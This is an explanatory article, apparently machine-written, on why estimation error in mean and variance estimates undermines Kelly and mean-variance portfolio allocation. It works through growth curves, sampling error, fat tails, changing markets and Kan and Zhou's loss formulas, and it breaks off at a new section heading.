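# Why estimation error in means and variances undermines Kelly and mean-variance portfolio allocation in practice

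## The Kelly and mean-variance rules and the inputs they need

The Kelly rule and the mean-variance rule are formulas for deciding how much wealth to put into risky assets. Both need the mean and variance of each asset's returns, where the variance measures how widely returns scatter around the mean. With several assets, they also need the covariances, which measure how far the assets move together. An investor who knew the true values could compute the best position exactly, but real investors have only estimates from past returns. Kan and Zhou (2007), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, showed mathematically that treating these estimates as the true values can lead to very poor results on new data. How poor depends partly on the estimation error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value, and partly on how fast the payoff falls as the investor moves away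 from the best position. The formulas determine how fast it falls.

### A repeated bet

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) introduced the Kelly rule through the example of a gambler who receives advance results over an unreliable wire and can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is right 60% of the time, each dollar bet wins a dollar with probability 0.6 and loses a dollar with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 20 cents.

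A gambler who wants to maximize average wealth should stake everything on every bet. Average wealth then grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times the starting sum after ten rounds. But the chance of winning all ten bets is only 0.6%, and a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. A gambler who keeps betting this way goes broke with probability one.

Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the long product into a sum, and over many bets the law of large numbers fixes its average. The logarithm of wealth grows, per bet, at the rate

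g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of current wealth each time. This equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The share of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore long-run growth, is called the Kelly fraction, or full Kelly. Here it yields growth of 2.0% per bet, enough to double wealth about every 34 bets.

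Staking 10% lowers the growth rate to 1.5% per bet, and staking 30% lowers it by almost the same amount. Growth reaches zero at a stake just below 39%. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) sets out a theorem that wealth almost surely shrinks toward zero above that point, even though every bet still favours the gambler. Edward Thorp had used Kelly's rule at blackjack in the early 1960s and later used it in the securities markets.

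Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how much the gambler values money. He also recognized that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. In his example, a gambler who may bet one dollar a week, and may never reinvest the winnings, should maximize the average gain. Some economists have objected to the rule on broader grounds, and Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, accept that it does not suit every investor even in the long run.

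### The growth curve

Stocks do not pay out like coin tosses, but the reasoning carries over. Tepelyan and Lam rewrite the Kelly fraction of a win-or-lose-everything bet in terms of its mean return μ and variance σ²:

f* = μ / (μ + σ²/(1 + μ)).

The 60% bet has μ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.96, and the formula gives 20% again. The simpler ratio μ/σ² gives 20.8%. The two answers get closer as the edge shrinks, and the simpler ratio is exact for an asset whose price moves in a long series of tiny steps.

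To derive it, let r be the return on a riskless asset such as a Treasury bill. An asset's excess return is its return minus the riskless return over the same period. From here on, μ is the mean of the excess return and σ is its standard deviation, both per year. An investor holds a share f of wealth in the asset and the rest in the riskless asset. If f is above 1, the investor is using leverage, which means borrowing at rate r to buy more of the asset.

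Over a short time dt, wealth grows by a small proportion y with mean (r + fμ)dt and variance f²σ²dt. For small y, ln(1 + y) is very nearly y − y²/2. The average of y² is almost entirely variance, because the square of the mean is of order dt² and disappears as the steps shrink. Averaging and dividing by dt gives the growth curve:

g(f) = r + fμ − f²σ²/2.

Thorp derives it by dividing the year into ever more steps, each with two possible outcomes, and notes that any bounded distribution with the same mean and variance leads to the same limit. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, Peters (2009) derives the same curve from geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of a price that moves continuously and at random.

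The last term is the reduction in growth caused by volatility. An investor who gains 20% and then loses 20% ends up with 96% of the original sum, and the shortfall grows with the square of the swings. Doubling f doubles the reward but quadruples this reduction.

The curve is a parabola. Its slope, μ − fσ², is zero at

f* = μ/σ²,

the Kelly fraction. Excess growth, meaning growth above the riskless rate, is then μ²/(2σ²). The ratio θ = μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation, so excess growth at the peak equals θ²/2. At f = 2f* reward and drag cancel. An investor with twice the Kelly fraction takes large risks and, in the long run, grows no richer than someone who holds Treasury bills. Completing the square gives a more useful form of the same curve:

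g(f) = r + θ²/2 − σ²(f − f*)²/2.

Investing a fraction f instead of f* therefore lowers the annual growth rate by σ²(f − f*)²/2. This loss is very small when f is close to f*, but doubling the error quadruples it.

As a running example, suppose an asset has a mean excess return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.3 and its Kelly fraction is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, so for every $100 of wealth the investor borrows $50 and holds $150 of the asset. At this fraction, excess growth reaches its maximum of 4.5% a year.

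| Share of wealth in the asset | Multiple of f* | Standard deviation of the portfolio's return, per year | Excess growth, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 15% | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30% | 4.5% |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 45% | 3.4% |
| 3.0 | 2 | 60% | 0.0% |
| 4.0 | 2.67 | 80% | −8.0% |

Overshooting and undershooting by the same amount reduce growth equally, but overshooting is riskier. The positions of 0.75 and 2.25 both give 3.4% growth, and the larger one is three times as volatile.

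The example's inputs are close to what people assume for the American stock market. Peters uses a mean excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 18% as rough values for the S&P 500 index and gets a Kelly fraction of 1.54. Thorp's rough estimates for the same index are 5% and 15%, which give 2.22. The difference of three percentage points in the standard deviation makes Thorp's Kelly fraction 44% larger than Peters's.

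Peters also expects the formula to overstate the best leverage, because it assumes free and continuous trading, exact knowledge of μ and σ, and loans at the riskless rate. He guesses that the best leverage in the real market is near 1. Borrowing costs alone could explain the difference. If the investor in the running example had to borrow at two percentage points above the riskless rate, the best position would fall from 1.5 to 1.

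### Many assets

Harry Markowitz started from a different problem, how to divide wealth among many securities. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the idea of simply maximizing expected return, because it puts everything into the security with the highest mean and never prefers a diversified portfolio. He proposed that investors treat mean return as desirable and variance as undesirable. In the form that Kan and Zhou use, the mean-variance rule chooses the portfolio weights w that maximize

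U(w) = w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw.

Here μ lists the mean excess returns of N risky assets. Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of the variances of all assets and the covariances of every pair. The first term is the portfolio's mean excess return, and w′Σw is its variance. The number γ is the investor's risk aversion, which sets the penalty on variance. U itself is a certainty equivalent: the riskless return, over and above r, that the investor would accept in exchange for the risky portfolio. The solution is

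w* = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

with any remaining wealth in the riskless asset. The highest attainable U is θ²/(2γ), where θ now stands for the Sharpe ratio of the best attainable portfolio and θ² = μ′Σ⁻¹μ.

With a single asset, the solution reduces to μ/(γσ²). With several, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ replaces dividing by the variance and also adjusts for correlations between assets. This adjustment can make the weights very sensitive to small changes in the means. For example, if two assets each have a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.9 and γ = 1, the rule puts 0.79 of wealth into each. If one mean falls to 5%, the weights become 1.97 and −0.53, so the investor sells the slightly worse asset short and holds far more of the other.

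The formula also needs many inputs. Ten assets require 10 means, 10 variances and 45 covariances, or 65 inputs in all, and a hundred assets require 5,150. Markowitz split portfolio choice into two stages, forming the beliefs about future returns that supply these inputs and then choosing a portfolio based on them. His article dealt only with the second stage.

In the one-asset case with γ = 1, U is exactly the excess growth from the growth curve. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, show that the match extends to many assets if one replaces the logarithm of wealth with its quadratic approximation. The Kelly weights are then Σ⁻¹μ, and the highest excess growth is half the squared Sharpe ratio. Kelly is thus approximately the mean-variance rule with a risk aversion of 1, and a more cautious investor holds 1/γ of the Kelly position, which gamblers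 call fractional Kelly. The same analysis of estimation error can therefore serve both rules.

### When the approximation fails

For ordinary stocks without leverage, the quadratic approximation is very accurate. Rising and Wyner compared exact and approximate growth rates for the S&P 500 stocks that traded continuously from 1999 to 2010. The average difference was about four millionths, excluding one retailer whose share price nearly quadrupled in a day.

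The approximation is less accurate for large gains and losses. Levermore (2022), in *Portfolios that Contain Risky Assets*, tabulates the errors. A 20% loss lowers the logarithm of wealth by 0.223, and the approximation gives 0.220. A 50% loss lowers it by 0.693, but the approximation gives only 0.625. The approximation understates the effect of every loss. Levermore suggests trusting it only when the portfolio's return in each period stays between a loss of one third and a gain of one half, and highly leveraged portfolios often leave that range.

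A sudden price jump can push a portfolio's return outside the range where the quadratic approximation to log wealth is accurate. In the crash of October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 23% in one session. An investor with 1.5 times wealth in such an index would lose about 35%, and the approximation would still be tolerable. At 3 times wealth, the loss is 69%, and the logarithm of wealth falls by 1.17, compared with 0.93 under the approximation. At 4.4 times wealth, the investor loses everything. *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (Vlasiuk, 2025) gives the exact limit for a leveraged investor with f times wealth in an asset. If the asset can lose more than 1/f of its value in one period, however small the chance, expected log growth is minus infinity.

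The growth curve avoids this outcome only because its derivation assumes the investor can trade continuously and sell as prices fall. *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007) shows that when returns are lognormal, as they are under geometric Brownian motion, a Kelly investor who trades only at intervals cannot use leverage at all. Over any fixed period, such returns leave some chance of a fall arbitrarily close to 100%. Thorp's inputs for the shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, give a Kelly fraction of 6.2, but he advises against using it because prices can jump. At that leverage, a fall of 16% is enough to ruin the investor.

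In the running example, the quadratic formula is reasonably accurate near the Kelly fraction of 1.5. For positions of three or four times wealth, the growth rates it gives in the table are likely to be too high.

### Estimates in place of true values

So far the investor has known μ and Σ. In practice the investor has a record of T past periods, the estimation window, and computes from it a sample mean μ̂ and a sample covariance matrix Σ̂. The plug-in rule puts these estimates into the allocation formula as if they were the true values:

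ŵ = (1/γ) Σ̂⁻¹μ̂.

A Kelly investor with one asset invests the fraction f̂ = μ̂/σ̂² of their wealth in it, where μ̂ and σ̂² are the estimated mean and variance. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) names two main criticisms of Kelly investing, its high sensitivity to errors in these inputs and its large short-term risk.

One can judge the resulting portfolio in two ways. In-sample performance is performance on the data that produced the estimates, and for the plug-in rule it equals θ̂²/(2γ). Out-of-sample performance is performance on data that played no part in the estimates. In a historical test this means later returns. In theoretical work one can do better and apply the estimated weights to the true parameters, as Kan and Zhou do:

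Ũ(ŵ) = ŵ′μ − (γ/2) ŵ′Σŵ.

Suppose the investor in the running example knows that σ is 20% but has to estimate the mean, whose true value is 6%. Past returns give only an imprecise estimate of the mean, which could easily be 3% or 9%.

| Estimated mean | Plug-in Kelly position | Excess growth in sample | True excess growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.75 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 6% | 1.5 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
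| 9% | 2.25 | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| 12% | 3.0 | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The in-sample growth rate rises with the square of the estimated mean. True growth peaks at 4.5% when the position is f*, so any error in the position lowers it. An investor whose estimate is twice the true mean expects wealth to grow 18 percentage points a year faster than Treasury bills, but it grows at the same rate as bills.

The out-of-sample Sharpe ratio would not show this, because leverage scales the mean and the standard deviation alike, leaving the ratio at 0.3 in every row of the table. Kan and Zhou therefore prefer to measure performance by the certainty equivalent, which for γ = 1 is the excess growth in the last column.

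## What past returns reveal about a mean and a variance

If an asset has a true mean excess return of 6% and the running example's standard deviation of 20%, ten years of returns will give an estimated mean of 12% or more about one time in six, and a negative estimate equally often. Chance alone can produce these errors, even if the investor makes no mistake and the market doesn't change.

Estimates from one period may differ from those of the next either by chance or because the distribution of returns changed (non-stationarity). If the distribution stays the same, the sample mean and variance are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the record grows. But convergence can be very slow, and the estimates may swing widely over any span that matters to an investor. If the distribution changes, estimates from a longer record may converge to an average of past conditions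 that no longer hold.

A short record of returns cannot show whether a security's mean return is fixed or changes over time. *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* (Broadie, 1993) gives the example of a security that returns −10%, 5% and 18% in three successive years. A fixed normal distribution with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 13% could easily produce those returns, and so could a distribution whose mean changes over time.

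### Why the mean is harder to estimate than the variance

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the two estimates improve in different ways as data accumulate. Take a record of T years and divide it into n equal intervals, each of length Δ = T/n. If the price moves continuously and at random, the logarithmic return over interval k is

x_k = mΔ + σ√Δ ε_k,

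where m is the mean logarithmic return per year and the ε_k are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The natural estimate of m is the sum of the x_k divided by T. But the sum of logarithmic returns is just the logarithm of the last price minus the logarithm of the first, so every price in between cancels out. The variance of the estimate is σ²/T, and its standard error, the typical size of its error, is

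σ/√T.

The number of observations n does not appear. Daily data give no better estimate of the mean than the first and last prices alone. (The mean excess return μ exceeds the mean logarithmic return, measured above the riskless rate, by σ²/2. Adding this back makes almost no difference to the standard error, because the variance is much easier to estimate.)

For the variance, every price in the record helps. Over a short interval the mean is tiny compared with the noise. In the running example a trading day has a mean excess return of 0.02% and a standard deviation of 1.3%. Each squared return is therefore close to σ²Δε_k², which has mean σ²Δ and variance 2σ⁴Δ². Adding up n of them and dividing by T gives an estimate of σ² with variance 2σ⁴/n. As a fraction of the true variance, the standard error is

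√(2/n),

and it shrinks as the investor samples more often. The following table applies both formulas to ten years of data in the running example.

| Returns sampled | Observations | Standard error of the mean | Relative error of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 10 | 6.3 points | 45% |
| Monthly | 120 | 6.3 points | 13% |
| Weekly | 520 | 6.3 points | 6% |
| Daily | 2,520 | 6.3 points | 3% |

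The result for the mean does not depend on this model of prices. *Parametric Inference for Discretely Observed Subordinate Diffusions* (2017) simulates a process that jumps and tends to return to a long-run mean. Sampling the process 100 times as often over the same 2,000 days had little effect on the standard error of that mean.

After ten years, the standard error of 6.3 points is still larger than the 6% mean. Even if the estimate were exactly right, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −6% to 18%. Sample means from two successive decades have independent errors, so they typically differ by 6.3 × √2 = 8.9 points even if the return distribution has not changed. A t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for concluding that the mean is not zero, takes 44 years of data, because the standard error σ/√T must fall to 3 points. In general it takes 4/θ² years, where θ is the Sharpe ratio,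 so the mean can be distinguished from zero quickly only for assets with high Sharpe ratios. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 400 years.

Two decades of real returns also give only a rough estimate of the mean. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) reports a volatility of 19% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.45 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, between 2005 and 2025. Those figures imply a mean excess return of about 8.6%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 17%, even though the period included some very good years for American stocks.

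Comparing assets is hard for the same reason. Broadie considers two securities with mean monthly returns of 1.5% and 1.0%, each with a standard deviation of 7%, and a correlation of 0.5. An investor who picks the one with the higher sample mean needs 321 months of data, almost 27 years, to be right 90% of the time. If the correlation is 0.1, this takes about 50 years. By contrast, distinguishing a standard deviation of 7% from one of 6% with the same reliability takes less than five years of data.

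A small error in the variance can still matter to an investor who chooses among many assets. *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) gives the example of a thousand identical securities with 60 monthly returns each. By chance, about ten should have a sample standard deviation below 80% of the true value. An investor who knew the mean but relied on the sample variances would hold more than one and a half times the Kelly position in each of those ten.

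### A confidence interval for the Kelly fraction

The estimated Kelly fraction f̂ = μ̂/σ̂² contains the errors of both inputs. Sinclair, in *Confidence intervals for the Kelly criterion*, shows how to calculate its variance. For one asset a first-order approximation is enough to see where the uncertainty comes from. When returns are normal, the sample mean and the sample variance are independent, so their contributions simply add:

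Var(f̂) ≈ 1/(σ²T) + 2f*²/n.

With ten years of monthly data in the running example, error in the estimated mean contributes 2.5 to the sampling variance of the Kelly fraction, and error in the estimated variance contributes 0.04. The standard error of the Kelly fraction is therefore about 1.6, while its true value is 1.5.

An investor who estimated the fraction at exactly 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 4.6. At the low end, the investor would sell the asset short for 1.6 times their wealth, and at the high end, they would borrow $360 for every $100 of wealth to buy more of it. Switching to daily data would barely narrow the interval, while a hundred years of data would narrow it to between 0.5 and 2.5. If the investor knew the mean and had to estimate only the variance, ten years of monthly data would give an interval from 1.1 to 1.9.

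For SPY, the figures from Edén Wallberg and Karolin give a Kelly fraction of 2.4, with an interval from about zero to 4.7. That interval runs from staying out of the market to using so much leverage that a fall like that of October 1987 would have caused severe losses.

Dividing by a noisy variance also makes the position slightly too large on average. A formula that Kan and Zhou use puts this bias at 2.6% for one asset and 120 observations. The bias is trivial compared with the random error, but it grows quickly as the number of assets approaches the number of observations. The random error is serious even with few assets. *The sampling error in estimates of mean variance efficient portfolio weights* (1997) tested the weights of a portfolio of 11 national stock indexes the way one tests regression coefficients, and found large sampling errors with 20 years of data.

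*Estimating Kelly Fraction*, a conference presentation, describes how to use a bankroll's history to calculate a confidence interval for the multiple of the Kelly stake that a gambler has been betting. If the bankroll follows geometric Brownian motion, this multiple equals the variance of its returns divided by their mean. The mean is again the main source of uncertainty.

### Fat tails and autocorrelation

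The formula √(2/n) assumes that returns are normal and independent. Actual returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are far more common than under a normal distribution. The usual measure of fat tails is the kurtosis κ, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For independent returns, the relative error of the variance estimate is about √((κ − 1)/n). With ten years of daily data, the error is therefore 6% at a kurtosis of 10 and 11% at a kurtosis of 30, instead of 3% for normal returns. If the kurtosis is infinite, a few extreme days dominate the estimate and it converges even more slowly. The standard error of the mean is still σ/√T as long as the variance is finite.

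Some models of returns have no finite variance. Vlasiuk analyses one such family, the Lévy-stable distributions, by counting only returns below a cutoff. The best fraction to invest then depends on the period over which returns are measured. With a tail index of 1.7, where 2 gives the normal distribution, going from daily to monthly returns lowers the fraction by about 40%. The investor therefore has no single variance to estimate, even with unlimited data.

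Autocorrelation, the correlation of returns with earlier returns, can also bias the variance estimate, and more data do not remove the bias. Merton explains that some stocks in an index last trade an hour or more before the close, so the index at 4 p.m. contains old prices, and part of today's news moves it tomorrow. This makes daily changes look smoother than they are. For 1962 to 1978, Merton estimated that the raw daily figures captured only 59% of the true variance. An investor who used them uncorrected would have taken a position 1.7 times the correct size, even though the formula for sampling error would have indicated accuracy within 2% or 3%.

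Very fine sampling has limits, even though trading is much faster now. *Analysis of Realized Volatility for Nikkei Stock Average* (2017) found a distortion at the shortest intervals and suggested that it may come from microstructure noise, small price movements caused by the mechanics of trading.

Autocorrelation also affects the standard error of the mean. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous month's, and the correlation fades geometrically at longer lags, the standard error is about 11% larger than the formula for independent returns gives. Negative autocorrelation makes it smaller.

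### When the market itself changes

We have so far assumed that the true mean and variance are fixed, but in real markets the variance clearly changes. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, a pattern known as volatility clustering, and some turbulent stretches last for years. Merton estimated the variance of the American stock market in thirteen successive four-year periods from 1926 to 1978. The annualized standard deviation was 46% in 1930–34 and 11% in 1962–66. Sampling error in a variance estimated from 48 monthly returns would be about 20%, so chance cannot explain why these two variances differ by a factor of more than sixteen.

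How an investor should respond to a rise in volatility depends on what happens to the mean, and Merton considered three possibilities. If the mean excess return rises in proportion to the variance, the Kelly fraction does not change. If the mean rises in proportion to the standard deviation, a move from 11% to 46% volatility cuts the Kelly fraction to about a quarter of its earlier value. If the mean does not change, the same move cuts the fraction to about a sixteenth. Merton thought it would be difficult to choose among models of the mean by looking at realized returns.

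Changing volatility also makes a simple average a poor estimate of the mean, because turbulent years are much noisier than calm ones but get the same weight. In Merton's data, the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.39 when calculated as the average excess return divided by the standard deviation, and 0.65 after adjusting for changing volatility. Leaving out the four years from 1930 to 1934 changed the simple estimate by 33% and the adjusted one by 8%.

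The mean is likely to change as well, because interest rates, valuations and investors' appetite for risk all vary. But such a change is very hard to detect in returns. If the true mean in the running example fell from 6% to zero, the investor would need 89 years of data on each side of the change for the difference between the two sample means to reach two standard errors.

Broadie looked for changes in monthly returns on five American asset classes, from small stocks to Treasury bills, between 1926 and 1988. The test splits a record in half, measures the difference between the two halves' estimates, and then repeats this many times with the months in random order. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, the true value probably changed. For standard deviations, the real difference exceeded 97% of the shuffled ones with 20 years of data and at least 99% with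 30 years or more. For means, it exceeded at most 89%, even with 50 years.

Broadie explains that a change in the mean is hard to detect for the same reason that two means are hard to tell apart. The test therefore provides little evidence that means were stable. Its positive result for standard deviations may not reflect a permanent change either. Shuffling the months breaks up volatility clusters, so a long turbulent spell in one half could produce the same result.

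### How far back to look

When the mean and variance of returns change over time, a short window gives noisy estimates, a long window gives stale ones, and no length is best in every case. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated economic relationship that drifts over time. Estimates from 40 observations were erratic, those from 160 were smooth but lagged far behind the truth, and those from 80 were the least bad.

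One year of daily data gives a variance estimate with a relative error of about 9% if returns are normal, so an investor can discard older data and still have a usable estimate. But a short window is not necessarily better. In a test of Kelly sizing in *Conformal Kelly* (2026), a volatility estimate from before 2016, held fixed for six years, led to slightly higher growth than one the system kept updating, though the difference was well within the range of chance.

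For the mean, old data are often worth keeping even when they are wrong. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give an exact formula for the forecast error when a mean has shifted once. Suppose it shifted by d points b years ago, and the investor averages the last W years of returns, where W is at least b. Leaving out the unavoidable noise in the next return, the mean squared error is

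σ²/W + d²(1 − b/W)².

A longer window shrinks the first term (sampling noise) and increases the second (squared bias from data that predate the shift). The next table shows the square root of this sum, in percentage points, for the running example with a shift ten years ago.

| Estimation window | No shift | Shift of 3 points | Shift of 6 points | Shift of 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
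| 5 years | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 30 years | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 years | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

After a shift of 6 points, which is as large as the mean itself, a 50-year window still beats one that starts at the shift, though the best window is about 22 years. Minimizing the formula over W shows that the investor should use all the available data, however old, if the shift is smaller than σ/√(2b), which is 4.5 points here. The investor should discard nearly all the data from before the shift only if the shift is very large, such as 10 points.

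Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a similar result for regressions. Data from before a break is most useful when the break was small or recent, or when returns were less volatile before it. But the best window depends on the date and size of the break, and an investor with enough data to measure the size of a recent break accurately would already have a good estimate of the new mean.

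One way around this is to average the forecasts from many windows. In calculations with 100 observations, Pesaran and Pick found that averaging greatly reduced the forecast error after the mean shifted by one standard deviation of a single period's return, but slightly increased it after shifts a tenth of that size or smaller. Shifts in a stock market's mean return are probably that small. A change of 6 points a year is half a point a month, less than a tenth of the monthly standard deviation in the running example. When Pesaran and Pick applied the method to weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, averaging had the lowest forecast error overall, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

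The mean may also drift instead of jumping. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025) models it as a random walk and gives old returns less weight, because the mean has had more time to move since then. If the mean in the running example typically moves by one percentage point over a year, a return from twenty years ago gets about half the weight of last year's. The investor has to guess the speed of the drift, since it is at least as hard to estimate from past returns as the mean.

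If the mean drifts, even an endless record of returns leaves some error in the estimate of its current value. New returns add information about the current mean, but the drift makes older returns less informative, and eventually the two effects balance. Under the Kalman–Bucy filter, the standard method for tracking a moving target, the lowest attainable standard error is √(σσ_μ), where σ_μ is the typical movement of the mean over a year. For a drift of one point a year, this is 4.5 points, about the same as the standard error from twenty years of data with a constant mean.

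## The expected cost of using estimates as if they were true

The growth curve shows how much growth an investor loses from any error in a position, and the standard error of the mean gives the usual size of that error. Together they determine how much growth the plug-in rule loses on average.

### One asset

Suppose an investor knows the variance of a single asset and estimates only its mean, from T years of returns. The plug-in Kelly position is f̂ = μ̂/σ². The sample mean misses the true mean by a random amount with variance σ²/T, so the position misses f* by a random amount with variance 1/(σ²T). Holding f̂ instead of f* lowers annual growth by σ²(f̂ − f*)²/2. On average this comes to

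(σ²/2) × 1/(σ²T) = 1/(2T).

Neither μ nor σ appears in the result. A more volatile asset has a noisier sample mean, but a Kelly investor also holds less of it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

With ten years of data, the average loss, 1/(2T), is 5% a year. The running example offers at most 4.5% of excess growth, so the plug-in investor does half a percentage point worse a year, on average, than someone who keeps everything in Treasury bills. The two break even when 1/(2T) = θ²/2, which gives T = 1/θ², or about 11 years. The plug-in investor needs 22 years of data to keep half of the attainable growth, on average, and 111 years to keep 90%.

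The loss is also very uneven. It equals 1/(2T) times the square of a standard normal variable, so with ten years of data half of all investors lose less than 2.3 percentage points a year and still beat Treasury bills by at least 2.2 points. But about a third have a growth rate below that of bills, and one in twenty loses more than 19 points a year. These investors have either estimated the mean at more than 18% and hold more than 4.6 times their wealth in the asset, or estimated it at less than −6% and sell the asset short for more than 1.6 times their wealth.

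*Estimation of growth in fund models* (Kardaras, Koo and Ruf, 2022) derives the same 5% for an investor who starts with no opinion about the mean and updates by Bayes' rule for ten years. As the investor keeps learning, the yearly rate of loss falls as 1/(2t), where t is the number of years of data. Integrating this rate from year 10 to year 20 gives a total loss of ½ ln 2, or 0.35, an average of 3.5% a year. Over those ten years, the typical investor ends up with about 29% less wealth than someone who knew the true mean all along. The gap continues to widen after that, but more and more slowly.

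### Many assets

With N assets, the loss from holding weights ŵ instead of w* is

(γ/2)(ŵ − w*)′Σ(ŵ − w*).

This loss has the same quadratic form as before, with the covariance matrix in place of the variance. Kan and Zhou derived its exact average for the plug-in rule in three steps, assuming independent, normally distributed returns.

First, they assume that the investor knows Σ and estimates only the means. The average loss is then

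N/(2γT).

The N assets can be recombined into N uncorrelated portfolios, each with a mean to estimate. As with a single asset, the error in each mean lowers expected utility by 1/(2γT), so the total loss is N/(2γT) and doesn't depend on the assets' correlations or volatilities. The investor does better in cash whenever θ² is below N/T.

A new asset is therefore worth adding only if it raises θ² by more than 1/T. With ten years of data, an asset uncorrelated with all the others would need a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.32. The asset in the running example has a ratio of 0.3, so it would not be worth adding.

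Next, Kan and Zhou assume that the investor knows the means and estimates only Σ. The expected certainty equivalent is then k₁θ²/(2γ), where

k₁ = [T/(T − N − 2)] × [2 − T(T − 2)/((T − N − 1)(T − N − 4))].

Here T is the number of observations, which must exceed N + 4. The factor k₁ is always below 1 and turns negative when N is large enough relative to T. Errors in the covariance matrix thus remove a fixed proportion of what is attainable, while errors in the means subtract a fixed amount.

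When the investor estimates both, the expected certainty equivalent is

k₁θ²/(2γ) − NT(T − 2) / [2γ(T − N − 1)(T − N − 2)(T − N − 4)].

The last term is larger than N/(2γT). The plug-in rule multiplies Σ̂⁻¹ by μ̂, so noise in the inverse matrix magnifies the errors in the means. The total loss is therefore greater than the sum of the two separate losses, and Kan and Zhou call the difference the interaction.

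An investor has N = 10 assets, T = 60 months of returns and a best attainable Sharpe ratio of θ = 0.2 a month, or about 0.7 a year, which is good by most standards. Dividing by an estimated covariance matrix multiplies positions by an average of T/(T − N − 2) = 60/48, which makes them 25% too large. The expected loss from errors in the means alone is N/(Tθ²) = 10/2.4, or 417% of the attainable certainty equivalent. The loss from errors in the covariances alone is 43%. Only 6 of those 43 points come from the excess size, since 0.25² = 0.0625, and the other 37 come from random errors in the individual weights. The interaction between errors in the means and errors in the covariances adds a further 387%.

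The table below gives some of Kan and Zhou's results for a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2. Losses are percentages of the attainable certainty equivalent, and a total above 100% means the investor would have done better in cash.

| Assets | Months of data | Means alone | Covariances alone | Interaction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 42% | 4% | 6% | 52% |
| 1 | 240 | 10% | 1% | 0.4% | 12% |
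| 5 | 60 | 208% | 17% | 90% | 315% |
| 10 | 60 | 417% | 43% | 387% | 847% |
| 10 | 120 | 208% | 14% | 75% | 298% |
| 10 | 240 | 104% | 6% | 17% | 127% |
| 10 | 480 | 52% | 3% | 4% | 59% |
| 25 | 60 | 1,042% | 337% | 5,212% | 6,590% |
| 25 | 240 | 260% | 17% | 111% | 388% |
| 25 | 480 | 130% | 7% | 24% | 161% |

With ten assets, the plug-in rule needs 296 months of data, almost 25 years, before it beats cash. An investor who knew the covariances would still need 250 months, so most of the data is needed to estimate the means.

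Errors in covariances can cause larger losses than errors in means. With 25 assets, 60 months of data and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, Kan and Zhou's formula gives a loss of 337% from errors in the covariances alone and 260% from errors in the means. Covariance errors are a minor matter under the formula when the record is long and the assets are few. Many researchers had treated them as minor in general, partly because of simulations that Chopra and Ziemba published in 1993.

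That comparison uses monthly data, but the sample size in the formulas is the number of observations, not the number of years. Sixty months contain about 1,260 trading days. If daily returns were independent and normal, using them in the ten-asset example would cut the loss from covariances from 43% to 1% and the interaction from 387% to 12%. The loss from the means would stay at 417%. Daily sampling would therefore remove about half of the total loss, and the rest would still be more than four times the attainable certainty equivalent.

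The percentages in the table are the same for every level of risk aversion, because a more cautious investor holds less and so gains and loses proportionally less. But the quadratic formula behind them is much less reliable for a Kelly investor (γ = 1). In the ten-asset example, this investor's plug-in portfolio has a standard deviation of about 63% a month, compared with 20% for the true optimum. With normal returns, the investor would lose everything in about one month out of twenty. The formula puts expected growth at −15% a month, but it is actually minus infinity because ruin is possible in any month. At γ = 3, the standard deviation is 21% a month and the formula is much more reliable.

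### More assets or fewer

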